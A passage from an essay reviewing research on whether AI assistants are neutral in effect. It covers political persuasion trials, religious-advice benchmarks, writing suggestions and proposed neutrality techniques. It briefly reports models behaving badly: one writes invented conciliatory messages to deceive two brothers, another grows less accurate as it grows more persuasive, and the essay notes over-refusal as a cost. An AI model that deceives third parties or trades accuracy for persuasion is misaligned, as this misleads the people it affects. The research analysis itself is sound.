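Aldahoul's experiment also included a model instructed to present both sides. People who talked to it chose the conservative position about as often as people who hadn't talked to a model. The result is uncertain enough that a shift of a few points either way is possible, but this is the most direct test of a balanced assistant among these experiments, and its result supports the developers' position.

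Some people may still have changed their minds. The researchers recorded each person's position only once, after the conversation, so they couldn't see people switching in opposite directions. They also pooled results from several proposals. If balanced conversations favour whichever side is in the minority, as in the invented town, they will help conservatives on some proposals and liberals on others, and the two effects may cancel in the total. To find out whether its balanced answers weaken support for popular policies, a developer would have to look at each proposal separately, with many more participants.

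Many people use an assistant as they once used a search engine, so search is the most realistic comparison. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) asked 1,147 people in the UK to research two of four topics: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19 policy. About half used GPT-4o, Claude or Mistral with standard settings, and the rest used a search engine. Before and after the research, everyone rated true and false statements and progressive and conservative opinions.

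Researching topics with a chatbot or a search engine made people believe more of the true statements and fewer of the false ones. It also made them agree more with progressive views and less with conservative ones on those topics. Each change was nearly the same size with either tool. The chatbot users finished slightly sooner, in about 18 minutes instead of 20.

In this experiment, the chatbots moved people towards progressive views compared with not researching a topic, but made no detectable difference compared with a web search. A critic could cite the first result to argue that the chatbots weren't neutral in effect, and a developer could cite the second to argue that they were. The answer depends on the baseline, as it did for the partisan feed in the invented town, but these figures come from real people.

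The similarity between the effects of chatbots and web search is also uncertain. Luettgau and colleagues estimate the progressive shift at 0.23 on their statistical scale and the difference between the tools at 0.02, but the plausible range for that difference runs from −0.12 to 0.16. The chatbots' effect could have been about 50% larger than the search engine's, or much smaller. The models are also from 2024, and search engines have since put AI summaries at the top of their results, so a web search is no longer a source without AI.

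In a second study, with 1,711 participants, Luettgau and colleagues told GPT-4o to be persuasive or to flatter users' existing beliefs, and neither instruction changed the outcome. This appears to conflict with Hackenburg's results. The results may differ because Luettgau's participants were looking up information on a topic, and so were less exposed to one sustained argument than people whose whole task was to discuss their opinion.

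Other studies of informative chatbots mostly measure learning. Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, assigned Americans to ChatGPT, Google or no help, and asked about crime rates and vaccine safety. People learned more with either tool than with no help, and the two tools did not differ substantively. *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026) measured knowledge and confidence before and after chatbot conversations in the United States and India. In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), users of a voting-advice chatbot mostly agreed that they understood the political landscape better, with a median rating of 5 out of 7. *Search or Chat?* (2026) compares how well people reason about debated topics after using GPT-5 mini or a search engine. Gains in knowledge don't show whether opinions changed, because a user can learn a lot and keep her opinion, or abandon it after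 learning one fact.

In research on polarisation, the chatbot often has a role that an assistant doesn't normally have. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), Democrats and Republicans chose an issue they cared about and discussed it with a chatbot that represented a political group. As the title indicates, such conversations can soften hostility between partisans, but this doesn't show what happens when someone asks an assistant for information and gets a balanced reply.

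| Study | What the model did | Compared with | Immediate result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potter and colleagues | Discussed both candidates' policies | Writing down one's own thoughts | 1.5 to 2.3 points towards Biden |
| Shu and colleagues | Summarised history as a teacher would | Wikipedia | 0.1 of a point more liberal on a five-point scale |
| Aldahoul and colleagues | Talked naturally about a proposal | Natural talk with a model of the opposite leaning | No shift detected |
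| Aldahoul and colleagues | Presented both sides | No conversation | No shift detected |
| Luettgau and colleagues | Helped people research a topic | Topics they didn't research | A shift towards progressive views |
| Luettgau and colleagues | Helped people research a topic | Web search | No difference detected |

There is little evidence on this question. These four experiments had about 5,500 participants in total, while Hackenburg's team alone had nearly 77,000. In their review of experiments showing that AI can change political attitudes, Stray and colleagues cited only Potter's for cases in which nobody intended to persuade. Only Potter's experiment covered candidates, and none of the four followed up with participants days or weeks later. Together they make it unlikely that one conversation with a default assistant moves the average user by five points or more, but they don't establish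 whether it moves her by one point, or in which direction.

### Informing and steering

If a better trial showed conclusively that an assistant moved its users two points to the left, whether this was a fault would depend on what moved them. Tech and Social Cohesion's *The AI changed my mind. Should it?* (2025) quotes Stray as saying that "a news bot that could never change your views would be dysfunctional". Stray sees no fault in persuasion by better facts and arguments.

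The tenant who turned against the rent cap can explain what changed her mind. If she later learned how the assistant had influenced her, she would probably feel informed rather than tricked. Her shift is still evidence that the assistant is not neutral in effect, but it is no reason to fault the developer.

An assistant can also change a user's mind by selecting which true statements to make. If her city's rent cap exempts new buildings, and the assistant explains how the cap harms newcomers without mentioning the exemption, part of the shift in her opinion comes from the omission, even though every sentence is accurate. Framing can shift opinions through wording alone. One account of a strike might describe workers standing up for themselves, while another describes a city brought to a halt. The reader learns the same facts from both, so if her opinion depends on which one she read, the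 wording has changed it without giving her a reason.

It is hard to separate informing users from selecting what they hear, because every answer leaves something out. One workable test is whether users' opinions would still shift if they heard the missing points. A researcher could give one group the assistant's answer and another group the same answer with the missing points added. If the second group's opinions shift much less, the omission caused the difference. If they shift about as much, the users had reasons that hold up when they know more.

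None of the four experiments includes this test. Shu's comes closest to isolating framing, since the AI summaries were accurate and covered the same events, although different summaries may also emphasise different facts. In Luettgau's, people learned true things and also became more progressive. The learning may have caused the shift, but the chatbots and the search results could also have shared an emphasis, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. A large number of facts doesn't show that a model is informing people honestly either, since Hackenburg's models became less accurate as they became more persuasive.

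Causes are harder to separate in conversations than in texts, because users help write the conversations. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) explains that randomly assigning people to a conversation shows the effect of the assignment, but not of what the conversation contained. In its example, a 40-year-old therapist and a 22-year-old internet troll are both assigned a rude chatbot. They will provoke different replies from it, and they also differ in ways that affect their opinions.

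The same problem affects Potter's finding that undecided voters moved further when the model's statements favoured Biden more strongly. The statements may have moved them, or people who were already warming to Biden may have asked friendlier questions about him and got friendlier answers. A researcher could avoid this problem by fixing the text in advance, as Shu and colleagues did, but then the study would not test the back-and-forth that makes assistants different from leaflets.

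### From one conversation to an electorate

A simple calculation turns the average shift among users into a shift in the electorate:

shift in the electorate = share of voters who consult an assistant × their average shift

If a third of voters consult an assistant about an election, and doing so moves them an average of 1.5 points towards one candidate, the electorate moves 1/3 × 1.5 = 0.5 points. A 50–50 race becomes 50.5–49.5, a one-point lead.

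These numbers are invented, though 1.5 points is at the low end of Potter's results. Luettgau and colleagues surveyed 2,499 UK adults just after the July 2024 election and estimated that 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot for political information relevant to their choice. At 13%, the same average shift would move the electorate by only 0.2 points. A share of one third is more plausible now that many more people use assistants.

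What people ask about also matters. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that information seeking, writing and document processing made up 89.5% of what users typed in political conversations, and that many of these concerned public services, courts or taxes, not elections. Asking for help with a benefits form is a political use of an assistant, but it differs from the five exchanges about two candidates in Potter's study.

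The effect would also shrink over time. If 40% of the shift remained after a month, roughly as in Hackenburg's experiments, the half-point effect would fall to 0.2 points for people who consulted the assistant a month before the vote. The effect of ordinary answers may fade faster or slower than that of deliberate persuasion. It would have little time to fade for people who consulted the assistant in the last days of a campaign.

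Distrust may protect some users. In Potter's experiment, people who were more excited than worried about AI moved 2.6 points towards Biden, while less trusting people moved 1.0. Aldahoul and colleagues, however, found no reliable difference by trust. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a general warning before a conversation with a persuasive model helps protect users, whereas warnings failed in Williams-Ceci's writing experiments. Users may find it easier to resist a chatbot that argues openly than a tool that finishes their sentences. Distrust also has a drawback, because users who discount everything an assistant tells them will discount the accurate parts too.

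Other sources compete with assistants for influence. In the UK survey, 54% of people had got political information from television in the previous four weeks and 36% from social media, compared with 9% from chatbots. Rival assistants could also offset each other. If two-thirds of users had an assistant that moved them 1.5 points to the left, and the other third had one that moved them 1.5 points to the right, the average shift would be 0.5 points to the left among users and less than 0.2 points across the electorate.

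That protection disappears if one provider dominates, or if the main providers' assistants all lean the same way. GPT, Claude and Gemini mostly lean the same way by default on American politics, so switching between them may not give a voter much balance. If a single assistant dominates, a change its developer makes for unrelated reasons could also alter the answers nearly everyone receives at once.

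Repeated use could make the effect larger than any single conversation suggests. Suppose a voter consults the assistant once a month, each conversation adds 1.5 points, and 40% of the accumulated shift survives until the next one. She is at 1.5 points after the first conversation and 0.6 + 1.5 = 2.1 after the second, and over time she approaches

1.5 / (1 − 0.4) = 2.5 points

If a third of voters behave this way, the electorate moves by about 0.8 points instead of 0.5. The 0.8 figure is probably too high, since later conversations will repeat arguments these voters have already heard. But they may come to rely on the assistant and check other sources less often, which would make the shift larger.

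Undecided voters in Potter's experiment moved much more than the average participant, giving Biden 4.2 more points after the conversation. They also have more reason to consult an assistant than people who already know how they will vote. If only a tenth of the electorate consulted one, but all of them were undecided and moved that far, the total would shift by 0.42 points, nearly as much as in the example with a third of the electorate.

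## Whether assistants change how people live and decide

Neutrality of effect covers how people live as well as what they think about public questions, so an assistant could leave every vote unchanged and still not be neutral. A user might keep her politics but stop taking her troubles to a priest. She might come to see a family duty as one option among several, or describe her own community's festival the way a foreigner would. Developers' tests of political bias would miss these changes, because an assistant can cause them without giving a slanted answer to a political question.

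### Whom people ask for advice

Many Americans say they would trust AI with questions people have traditionally taken to clergy. *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians* (2026) reports a November 2025 survey of 1,514 US adults. It is part of a series that Barna, a Christian research firm, produces with the faith-technology company Gloo. Among all adults, 30% agreed that AI's spiritual advice is as trustworthy as a pastor's. Among practising Christians, 34% agreed and 60% disagreed. In the same group, 72% worried about AI replacing spiritual leaders.

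According to Christianity Daily, four in ten Christians also said they use AI tools to help with prayer, Bible study or spiritual development. But someone who uses a tool to find psalms about grief may still talk to a pastor about their grief. Word In Black (2026) related the survey to Black Americans, who often turn to a pastor about addiction, illness or a broken marriage, and inferred that more people would now consult a chatbot instead. That may be true, but a single survey about trust can't show that anyone has stopped seeing a pastor.

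Some evidence suggests that chatbots do not simply replace other advisers. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 695 Americans in two studies. People who prayed and attended services more often also asked chatbots for moral advice more often, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.33. A general habit of asking for moral advice accounted for 81% of this link in one study and 66% in the other. In the second study, the link was also stronger among people with easier access to other advisers, the opposite of what one would expect if religious people turned to chatbots mainly because they had nobody else to ask.

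However, Zheng and colleagues left clergy out of their measure of other advisers, so they can't tell whether people take questions to chatbots instead of clergy. They also questioned each person only once, so they can't tell whether someone who asks both her sister and a chatbot one year goes on to ask only the chatbot the next.

*Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) uses logs to track use over time. The share of participants who treated ChatGPT as a companion at least once in a month rose from about 40% after May 2024 to nearly 70% by mid-2025. A single remark in a month was enough to count, and people who talk more to a chatbot don't necessarily talk less to their friends.

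Assistants may also influence whom users consult next. In Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026), David Wingate, a computer scientist at Brigham Young University, says that models suggest talking a problem over with a therapist, family or friends, but not with clergy of any faith. If users follow such suggestions, an assistant could send people from churches to therapists without expressing any view about religion. None of these studies measured how often users follow them.

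### What a choice-centred answer assumes

Wingate's remark summarises a 2026 study, *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, in which Wingate, Carty and colleagues put 150 everyday questions about matters such as grief, forgiveness and marriage to 27 models. Only about 8% of the answers mentioned any religion, religious practice or religious leader. The researchers also asked 1,125 US adults whether they would expect religion to come up. According to Axios, people expected it 59% of the time on grief, while models mentioned it 16% of the time. On family, parenting and forgiveness, the figures were 55% and 10%.

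The gap is probably smaller on a typical question, because Wingate and colleagues started with 343 questions and kept the 150 with the largest mismatch. They also asked people what they would expect in a conversation between two ordinary people, not what they would want from an assistant. People expected some religion even in an answer about the age of the universe, a question an assistant can answer accurately without mentioning religion. One answer presented as not mentioning religion ends by suggesting a "spiritual advisor", so the AI judge may have missed some mentions.

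An assistant can also leave religion out without favouring unbelief. Axios reports that when users asked about conversion, models steered them towards Catholicism, Baha'i and Sikhism, and away from Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism and agnosticism.

Some religious writers object more to the form of assistants' advice than to what it omits. In AI and Faith's essay *The Impossibility of Neutral Wisdom*, Joshua-Paul Rebelo considers a person who asks whether to put career or family first. He argues that an assistant that consistently treats this as a matter of personal preference has already favoured autonomy over obligation. A Confucian or a follower of Aquinas would say that some answers are better than others, whatever the person prefers. Rebelo founded a Christian AI assistant, so he has a stake in the argument, but it doesn't depend on Christianity being true.

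Kadous, Olsen and colleagues (2026), in *FaithfulBench*, tried to measure how well models' advice fits the traditions of the people who ask for it. They gave five models 555 personal dilemmas from eight traditions, including secular philosophy. After each answer, the user pushed back once. Two AI judges then scored the advice from −1 (it went against the tradition) to +1 (a wise companion from the tradition would endorse it).

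When the models weren't told the user's tradition, the average score was +0.45 for Buddhism, Taoism and secular philosophy, +0.10 for Eastern Christianity, Judaism and Protestantism, and −0.03 for Catholicism and Sunni Islam. Kadous and colleagues read a sample of the low-scoring answers and found habits that they trace to secular counselling. Models presented binding rules as options, treated guilt as a symptom to relieve, and recommended distance from difficult relatives. Anthropic's 2025 study of real conversations, *Values in the Wild*, similarly found that Claude stressed "healthy boundaries" unusually often when people asked about relationships.

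In one dilemma, a new employee has a weekly client meeting that clashes with Friday congregational prayer, and he has decided to pray alone at his desk. The model Inkling correctly explained that the congregational prayer is a separate obligation. It then told him that "only you can decide" whether to put it off, and called praying alone a "strategic choice". The two judges scored this answer −1 and −0.5.

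"Only you can decide" can mean that nobody else may decide for him, which many devout people would accept. It can also mean that only his own preferences make one decision better than another, which his tradition denies. An assistant could convey the first meaning without the second by saying that his tradition counts the prayer as binding, that praying at his desk doesn't fulfil it, and that he must decide whether to keep it. Inkling came close, but "strategic choice" suggests the second meaning. The religious complaint is therefore justified against some choice-centred answers, but not against every answer that leaves the decision to the user.

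These scores rate the advice itself and don't measure what happened to anyone who received it. No believers took part in the test, several of its authors work for religious organisations, and specialists audited samples from only three of the eight traditions.

A randomised trial of career reflection comes closer to measuring an effect on how people decide. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes the trial, in which Soh and colleagues had students, and later a larger online sample, reflect on their careers over four days. Some talked with a GPT-4o agent and others wrote in a journal. Those who talked with the agent ended up less committed to their career plans. A model that keeps presenting alternatives would be expected to have this effect, but any attentive listener might have it too, and the researchers had given the agent its own instructions. Becoming less committed can also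 be an improvement if the plan was bad.

### Asking for advice within a tradition

Developers can reply that a user who wants Catholic or Muslim advice only has to ask for it. The results of *FaithfulBench* mostly support this. In one version, *FaithfulBench* added a single line telling the model that the user was a practising member of the tradition and wanted to live by it. In another, it gave the model a one-page guide to giving advice in that tradition.

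| Model | Tradition not stated | Tradition stated | One-page guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.51 | +0.82 | +0.95 |
| Inkling | +0.48 | +0.79 | +0.95 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +0.35 | +0.69 | +0.88 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | +0.09 | +0.54 | +0.91 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.42 | −0.12 | +0.37 |

Four of the five models could give advice that the judges considered faithful, but they often didn't when nobody told them who they were advising. Rebelo answers that most users never think to name a tradition, so the default response shapes most of the advice people get.

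An earlier test helps to explain why users might not think to ask for advice from their own tradition. *JaleesBench* (Kadous and Olsen, 2026) contains 140 dilemmas based on a classical Islamic collection about conduct. Of these, 98 are problems that anybody might have, such as a colleague who takes credit for the user's work. A Muslim who wants to tell the team what that colleague is really like may think of this as an office problem, although in her tradition it is a question about backbiting. She would have to notice that before she could ask for Islamic advice. GPT-5.5 scored +0.28 on these dilemmas when it wasn't told the user's faith and +0.73 when it was. Ansari, an assistant built for Muslims, improved only from +0.48 to +0.53, because it was already designed to treat the user as Muslim.

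But no default would suit everyone. If an assistant brought up scripture whenever someone mentioned a colleague, many users would feel preached at. A secular default means believers have to ask for a religious perspective, while a religious default would shift the work of asking to everyone else.

Naming a tradition may also leave it unclear which advice is faithful to it. Kadous and colleagues prepared answers to 50 ordinary pastoral questions from the texts of seven Protestant traditions, and the advice differed in substance on 16% of the questions. Models that used a single guide for all Protestants scored +0.79 on Lutheran dilemmas but +0.32 on Methodist ones. Knowing the texts doesn't guarantee good advice either. One user wanted to reconcile two brothers with kind remarks that neither had made. Ansari found a genuine teaching that permits some untruths for the sake of peace, and wrote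 the false messages. Kadous and Olsen regard this as a misuse of the teaching.

A model may also stop following the user's tradition during the conversation. About one in six answers that began correctly scored lower after the user pushed back, even though the model had information about the user's faith. In one case, a Catholic had to decide about an assisted death for her dying father. GPT-5.6 Terra first explained the Church's objection and recommended palliative care. When she asked it to set the faith aside for a moment, it gave secular advice that put great weight on her father's choice, and its score fell from +1 to −1.

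The model may not have done anything wrong, since she had asked for a secular view. The benchmark scores advice against the tradition's texts, so it gives more weight to the commitment she stated first than to her later request. Someone who thinks people should be free to question their faith would give more weight to the later request. A high score therefore shows that advice follows the tradition, not that it is neutral between staying and leaving.

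### Writing with suggestions

An assistant that helps people write may also change how they describe their own lives. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write short pieces in English about a favourite food, a celebrity and a festival, and a short email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to write unaided and the rest to write with GPT-4o suggesting how to continue each sentence.

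Indians and Americans wrote more alike when they had suggestions. The average similarity between their texts on the same topic rose from 0.48 to 0.54, out of a maximum of 1. A simple program could identify the writer's country 90.6% of the time from unaided texts and 83.5% from texts written with suggestions. For the emails, which contained few obvious cultural references, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, when guessing "Indian" every time would have scored about 55%. The suggestions moved Indians towards the Americans' usual style more than they moved Americans towards the Indians'. Better grammar didn't explain the change.

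One Indian participant who wrote unaided about Diwali described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with the family. Another, who used AI suggestions, described lights, sweets, gifts and a time of "happiness and warmth". Both descriptions are accurate, but the second could also fit many other festivals.

The researchers had not asked GPT-4o for Western suggestions. When they added an instruction to give American ones, it behaved in much the same way, starting with Western suggestions and adapting once the writer supplied Indian context. It first suggested pizza or sushi as a favourite food, and its first suggestion for a festival was always Christmas.

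Agarwal and colleagues probably overstate how certain the rise in similarity is, because the thousands of pairs of texts they compared came from only 118 people, and each person's texts appeared in many pairs. There is also little evidence that the suggestions changed what participants liked. Among Indian participants, 13 of 24 chose an Indian celebrity without suggestions and 16 of 36 did with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Sentence completion also gives users less control than a chat assistant, which they can ask to say more about the goddess.

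AI assistance can also make people's ideas more alike. In a 2024 experiment, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser offered some writers ideas from GPT-4 for short stories. Readers rated the resulting stories as more creative on average, so each writer had a good reason to accept the help. But the stories were also more similar to one another.

None of this shows that someone who writes about Diwali in general terms will come to celebrate it differently. Accepting suggested words can affect what people think, since slanted writing suggestions can shift their political opinions. But those suggestions favored one side, unlike a sentence about sweets and gifts.

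### When members stop asking the elder

Suppose a farming congregation of 300 adults has always taken hard decisions to an elder. They bring her about 20 questions a week. For example, a son wants to leave the farm, a brother who drinks has asked for a loan, or a neighbour is taking more than his share of the water. Then the members start asking an AI assistant in private, and within two years they bring the elder only five questions a week. Every answer the assistant gives is accurate and respectful, explains the congregation's teaching correctly, and leaves the decision to the members.

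The evidence supports the beginning of this story. Religious people do ask chatbots for moral advice, and models tend to leave decisions to the user. But the fall from 20 questions to five is invented, and its consequences are conjecture, because none of the studies followed a community through such a change.

The congregation might lose the elder's help in settling disputes such as the quarrel over water. Each household describes the dispute to the assistant and gets a fair answer to its own description. The elder would have heard both households, and she might have remembered what their parents agreed. Even if the assistant's answers are accurate, they could leave the neighbours further apart than a conversation with her would have.

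She also used to learn from people's questions which families were in trouble, and could arrange help without saying why. When she allowed one family to work on a holy day because rain threatened the harvest, other families heard about it and did the same. Private answers don't spread like this, so households might gradually follow different rules while each believed it was keeping the teaching. With the elder answering only five questions a week, a younger member would also have less chance to learn her job by watching.

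Some community members would be much better off with an assistant. A woman whose husband hits her may have had nobody to ask for advice if the elder is his aunt. A young man with doubts could explore them without shaming his parents.

Many members might want to ask questions in private and also want the elder to stay as well informed as before. If one person stays silent, she knows almost as much, but if most of the 300 do, she no longer knows what is happening in the congregation. A developer could survey the members and find that nearly all of them liked the answers they got, without learning whether they were happy with the overall result.

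The elder could object that she has lost her role, but nobody was obliged to bring her their questions. Kymlicka's point about liberal freedoms applies here, since institutions may fairly lose people who are free to compare them with alternatives. Members who never used the assistant have a more serious complaint, because they lost a good mediator through other people's choices. But they can't fairly demand that their neighbours confide in her.

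A user has a stronger objection if the assistant changed how she decides without her noticing. Suppose she wanted to know her duty to her brother, and after many conversations she asks herself only what she is comfortable with. She could object that she never compared the two ways of deciding and chose the second. She could object for the same reason if the assistant regularly suggested a therapist and never mentioned the elder. But the woman with the violent husband could object just as strongly to an assistant that sent every question back to the elder.

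A state school probably changes such a community more than an assistant does, because children have to attend for years. Rawls accepted that schooling would cause some sects to lose members. But parents can read the syllabus and voters can change it, and teachers don't usually advise adults on whether to lend money to a brother.

A library is more like an assistant because people use it voluntarily and in private, and its books may also lead some members to leave the community. But the books disagree with one another, and each names its author. They also can't respond to what a reader says about her brother, so she may return with a better question for the elder, whereas an assistant can answer that question itself. Someone who accepts libraries therefore has good reason to accept the changes that come from an assistant's information, but needs a further argument to accept an assistant replacing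 the elder as an adviser.

A telephone helpline is a closer comparison because it gives private, personal advice from outside the community. Few people would close one to protect an elder's role. But callers usually know who runs the helpline and what it is for, and they are unlikely to ask it for advice about a wet harvest.

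## What could replace strict neutrality

If assistants can change users' opinions and habits without anyone intending it, a developer may wonder whether to promise neutrality at all. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no AI system can be fully neutral and that developers should approximate neutrality instead. They propose eight ways to do so. The steps in their argument don't all count against the same kind of neutrality.

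### What the impossibility argument rules out

Suppose a voter asks an assistant whether her state should raise its minimum wage from $12 to $15 an hour. Fisher and colleagues argue that the political spectrum has no neutral point, because moderate views are political views too. An assistant that recommended $13.50 would disagree with everyone who wants $12 or $15. But it could report what each side claims and what economists have found without recommending any wage. Someone must still decide what to include, such as whether to mention people who would abolish the minimum wage. No decision will seem fair to everybody, but that doesn't mean the developer must favour one of the two wages.

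They also point out that the idea of neutrality depends on values such as tolerance and civility, which not everyone shares. But they grant that neutrality of justification may be possible for people who accept those values.

Another step in the argument is the claim that doing nothing favours the stronger side. If the assistant refuses to discuss the minimum wage, a voter may hear only from the campaign with more money for advertising. This claim is about the effects of refusing, and it isn't always true. If the richer campaign's supporters were using the assistant to write most of the letters to local newspapers, a refusal would hurt that campaign more. In either case, the developer could have made the assistant refuse without wanting to help anyone.

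Fisher and colleagues argue that nobody can evaluate neutrality, because consequences are uncertain and outsiders can't fully know a decision-maker's intentions. But a developer can keep a promise that outsiders can't verify, and randomised trials can estimate at least the immediate effect of an answer.

Their technical argument is that training text and human raters introduce biases, and that chance variation can slant a particular answer even if the model is neutral on average. Biased text can give a model a leaning that nobody intended, so it doesn't rule out a neutral aim. Chance variation matters to the voter who gets the slanted answer but hardly affects the electorate, because errors in opposite directions mostly cancel out.

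Fisher and colleagues begin with Rawls's definition of neutrality of aim, which includes the word "intended", but most of their argument is about effects and equal treatment. They give good reasons to think that no assistant will have exactly neutral effects, or convince everyone that it treats all sides equally. A developer can still avoid doing anything in order to favour $12 or $15. Fisher and colleagues' approximations of neutrality are useful to a developer that has a neutral aim and also cares how its assistant treats and affects people.

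### Four kinds of answer

Refusal is the simplest of the four techniques that apply to a single answer. A refusal contains no slanted argument, and the voter can easily tell that the assistant has refused. But she gets no help, and an assistant that refuses too readily might not tell her what her employer already has to pay her. Refusing one side's requests more often than the other's would also make the assistant biased overall. As with the tenant, a refusal affects her opinion only if she turns to another source.

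An assistant using avoidance says something related to the question without answering it. It might reply that the state's minimum wage is $12 and that legislators last changed it five years ago. Fisher and colleagues warn that users may take such a fact as an endorsement of the current figure. The choice of fact can also influence users. A voter who reads that prices have risen by a fifth since the last change will probably become more supportive of a raise, while one who reads that neighbouring states have a $10 minimum may turn against it. Avoidance probably shifts fewer opinions than a full answer, but its influence will be harder to notice because the reply doesn't look like an argument.

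In Fisher and colleagues' third technique, reasonable pluralism (a term from Rawls), the assistant presents all the reasonable views. On the minimum wage, it would cover the gain to low-paid workers, the risk of fewer jobs or shorter hours, the effect on prices, and perhaps the view that tax credits would help poor families more. But somebody has to decide which views are reasonable, long answers can overwhelm people, and a weak claim may look stronger beside a well-supported one. This technique also gives users the most reasons to change their minds, although Aldahoul's experiment detected no overall shift after balanced conversations.

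The fourth technique is to label a slanted answer. The assistant could argue for $15 and note that its answer favours a raise. The label leaves the slant in place. Fisher and colleagues also found no existing tool designed to detect political bias in answers, and they warn that a model asked to examine its own answer could make the bias worse. Labels make most sense when a user asks for a one-sided essay. If a model can tell that its answer to an open question favours a raise, it could usually write a fairer answer instead.

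Experiments with warnings had mixed results, so a label may not change the answer's effect much. The Stanford HAI brief *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* is related, but it concerns labels that identify AI as the author, not labels that describe a text's politics.

Fisher and colleagues suggest a decision tree for choosing among these techniques. The voter's question about the minimum wage asks for an opinion, doesn't demand a particular side, and has a few well-known answers that fit into a balanced overview. The tree therefore leads to presenting the reasonable views. "Who is the best president?" has too many possible answers for an overview, so the tree leads to a different technique. If a developer publishes such a tree, outsiders can check whether the assistant follows it. But each branch requires a judgement, and people may disagree about whether a question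 has "multiple debated perspectives".

### Treating users alike or differently

An assistant can also be more or less neutral in how it treats different users. Under what Fisher and colleagues call uniform neutrality, the voter gets the same answer whether she washes dishes or owns the restaurant. This is fair in one way, but it prevents the assistant from mentioning an exemption for small firms only to their owners. The shared answer may also be slanted, and if it favours a raise, it pushes everyone who asks in the same direction, with nothing to offset the effect.

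Reflective neutrality is the opposite approach, in which the assistant matches each user's outlook. The name comes from therapists' practice of repeating a patient's thought back without judging it. The comparison is weak because the assistant can add new arguments for the user's outlook, while the therapist only repeats the thought.

Suppose half the voters rate their support for the raise at 70 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the other half rate theirs at 30. A matching assistant moves everyone five points further in the direction they already lean, to 75 and 25. Average support is still 50, so the assistant hasn't favoured either side overall, but the gap between the two groups has grown from 40 points to 50. This could count as neutral in effect to someone who cares only about the result of a vote, but not to someone who worries about polarisation.

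Developers could also tell users about the system's bias as a whole. Fisher and colleagues propose a "Political Nutrition Label", modelled on food labels. It would show where a system stands on several scales, such as economic and social ones, and describe its training data and the people who rated its answers. Different countries and languages would have separate labels. A government could require the labels, but Fisher and colleagues note that it might abuse this power, for example by making developers report how strongly a model supports the current leader. Civil society groups would be more independent, but they have less money and can't usually force companies to cooperate.

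A good label would help a school or a newspaper choose a model. It would probably help the voter less, because she would have to find it, remember it when she asked about wages, and work out how much to discount the answer.

The last technique relies on the whole market, where different assistants may lean different ways and users can compare or choose among them. Fisher and colleagues call this neutrality through diversity and express it as a requirement that the variance of the systems' answers exceed some threshold.

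Variance measures how far apart the assistants' answers are, not whether they balance. On a scale where negative numbers mean a lean towards a raise and positive numbers a lean against it, a market with assistants at −10, −30 and −50 has a variance of about 267, while one with assistants at −10, 0 and 10 has a variance of about 67. The first market is more diverse by this measure, although all its assistants favour a raise. A better requirement would also count how many people use each assistant, because a rival with few users won't offset the influence of one that most voters consult.

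### Which techniques models use

Fisher and colleagues tested ten models from 2024 and early 2025 to see which of the four answer-level techniques they used, and had GPT-4o classify the answers. The researchers wanted the models to present several views on contested political questions.

| Model | Presented several views | Took a side without a label | Avoided the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0% |
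| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 98.0% | 0% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 91.9% | 8.1% | 0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 69.1% | 20.8% | 8.7% |

The results look excellent for the first three models, but GPT-4o classified its own answers as well as other models', and two people who checked a small sample agreed with 75% of the labels. An answer can also present several views and still favor one, as many of GPT-5.5's answers did in the LessWrong repeat of the Washington Post's test.

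Models almost never labelled a slant unless the researchers told them to answer as a Democrat or a Republican. Given that instruction, Claude labelled 100% of its answers and GPT-4o labelled 84%, but these labels only repeated what the user had just requested.

Some models also presented several views when the researchers wanted a direct answer. On statements drawn from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Claude presented several views 69% of the time and avoided the question 17% of the time, while GPT-4o answered directly 65% of the time. Whether Claude was wrong depends partly on the statement. For example, the Declaration includes a right to protection against unemployment, and people disagree about how far governments should go to provide it.

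### How many views an answer represents

Presenting both sides may still leave out many people's views. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) describes a stricter ideal, Overton pluralism, in which a response includes every reasonable answer to the question. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of views that a society treats as reasonable.

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, worked out how to measure this. They recruited 1,208 Americans and used 60 questions, 15 on politics and 45 on subjects such as family and religion. Participants wrote down their own views, voted on other people's statements, and rated how well answers from eight models represented their perspective. A program grouped people who had voted alike. The researchers counted a group's view as represented if its members gave the answer an average of at least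 4 out of 5. The score for a question is then

score = groups whose view the answer represents / all groups

Suppose voters fall into five groups on the minimum wage: those who want $15, a smaller raise, no change, a decision by each city, or abolition. If only the $15 and no-change groups feel represented by an answer, it scores 2/5, or 0.4. A weighted version counts people instead of groups, so if those two groups contain 60% of voters, the answer scores 0.6.

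The eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.41 on average, so they typically represented fewer than half the groups. Counting a view as represented if any of the eight models represented it raises the score only to 0.69. When groups were weighted by size, the average was 0.48. An answer that represented only the largest group on each question would have scored 0.52, and only DeepSeek V3 beat that.

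These results don't prove that the models ignored popular views. Poole-Dayan and colleagues note that people in a large group may disagree about whether an answer represents them, which makes an average of 4 harder to reach. The program found between 3 and 19 groups for each political question, and a short answer can't adequately represent 19 views. Stray and colleagues add that including one group's view may make another group like the answer less.

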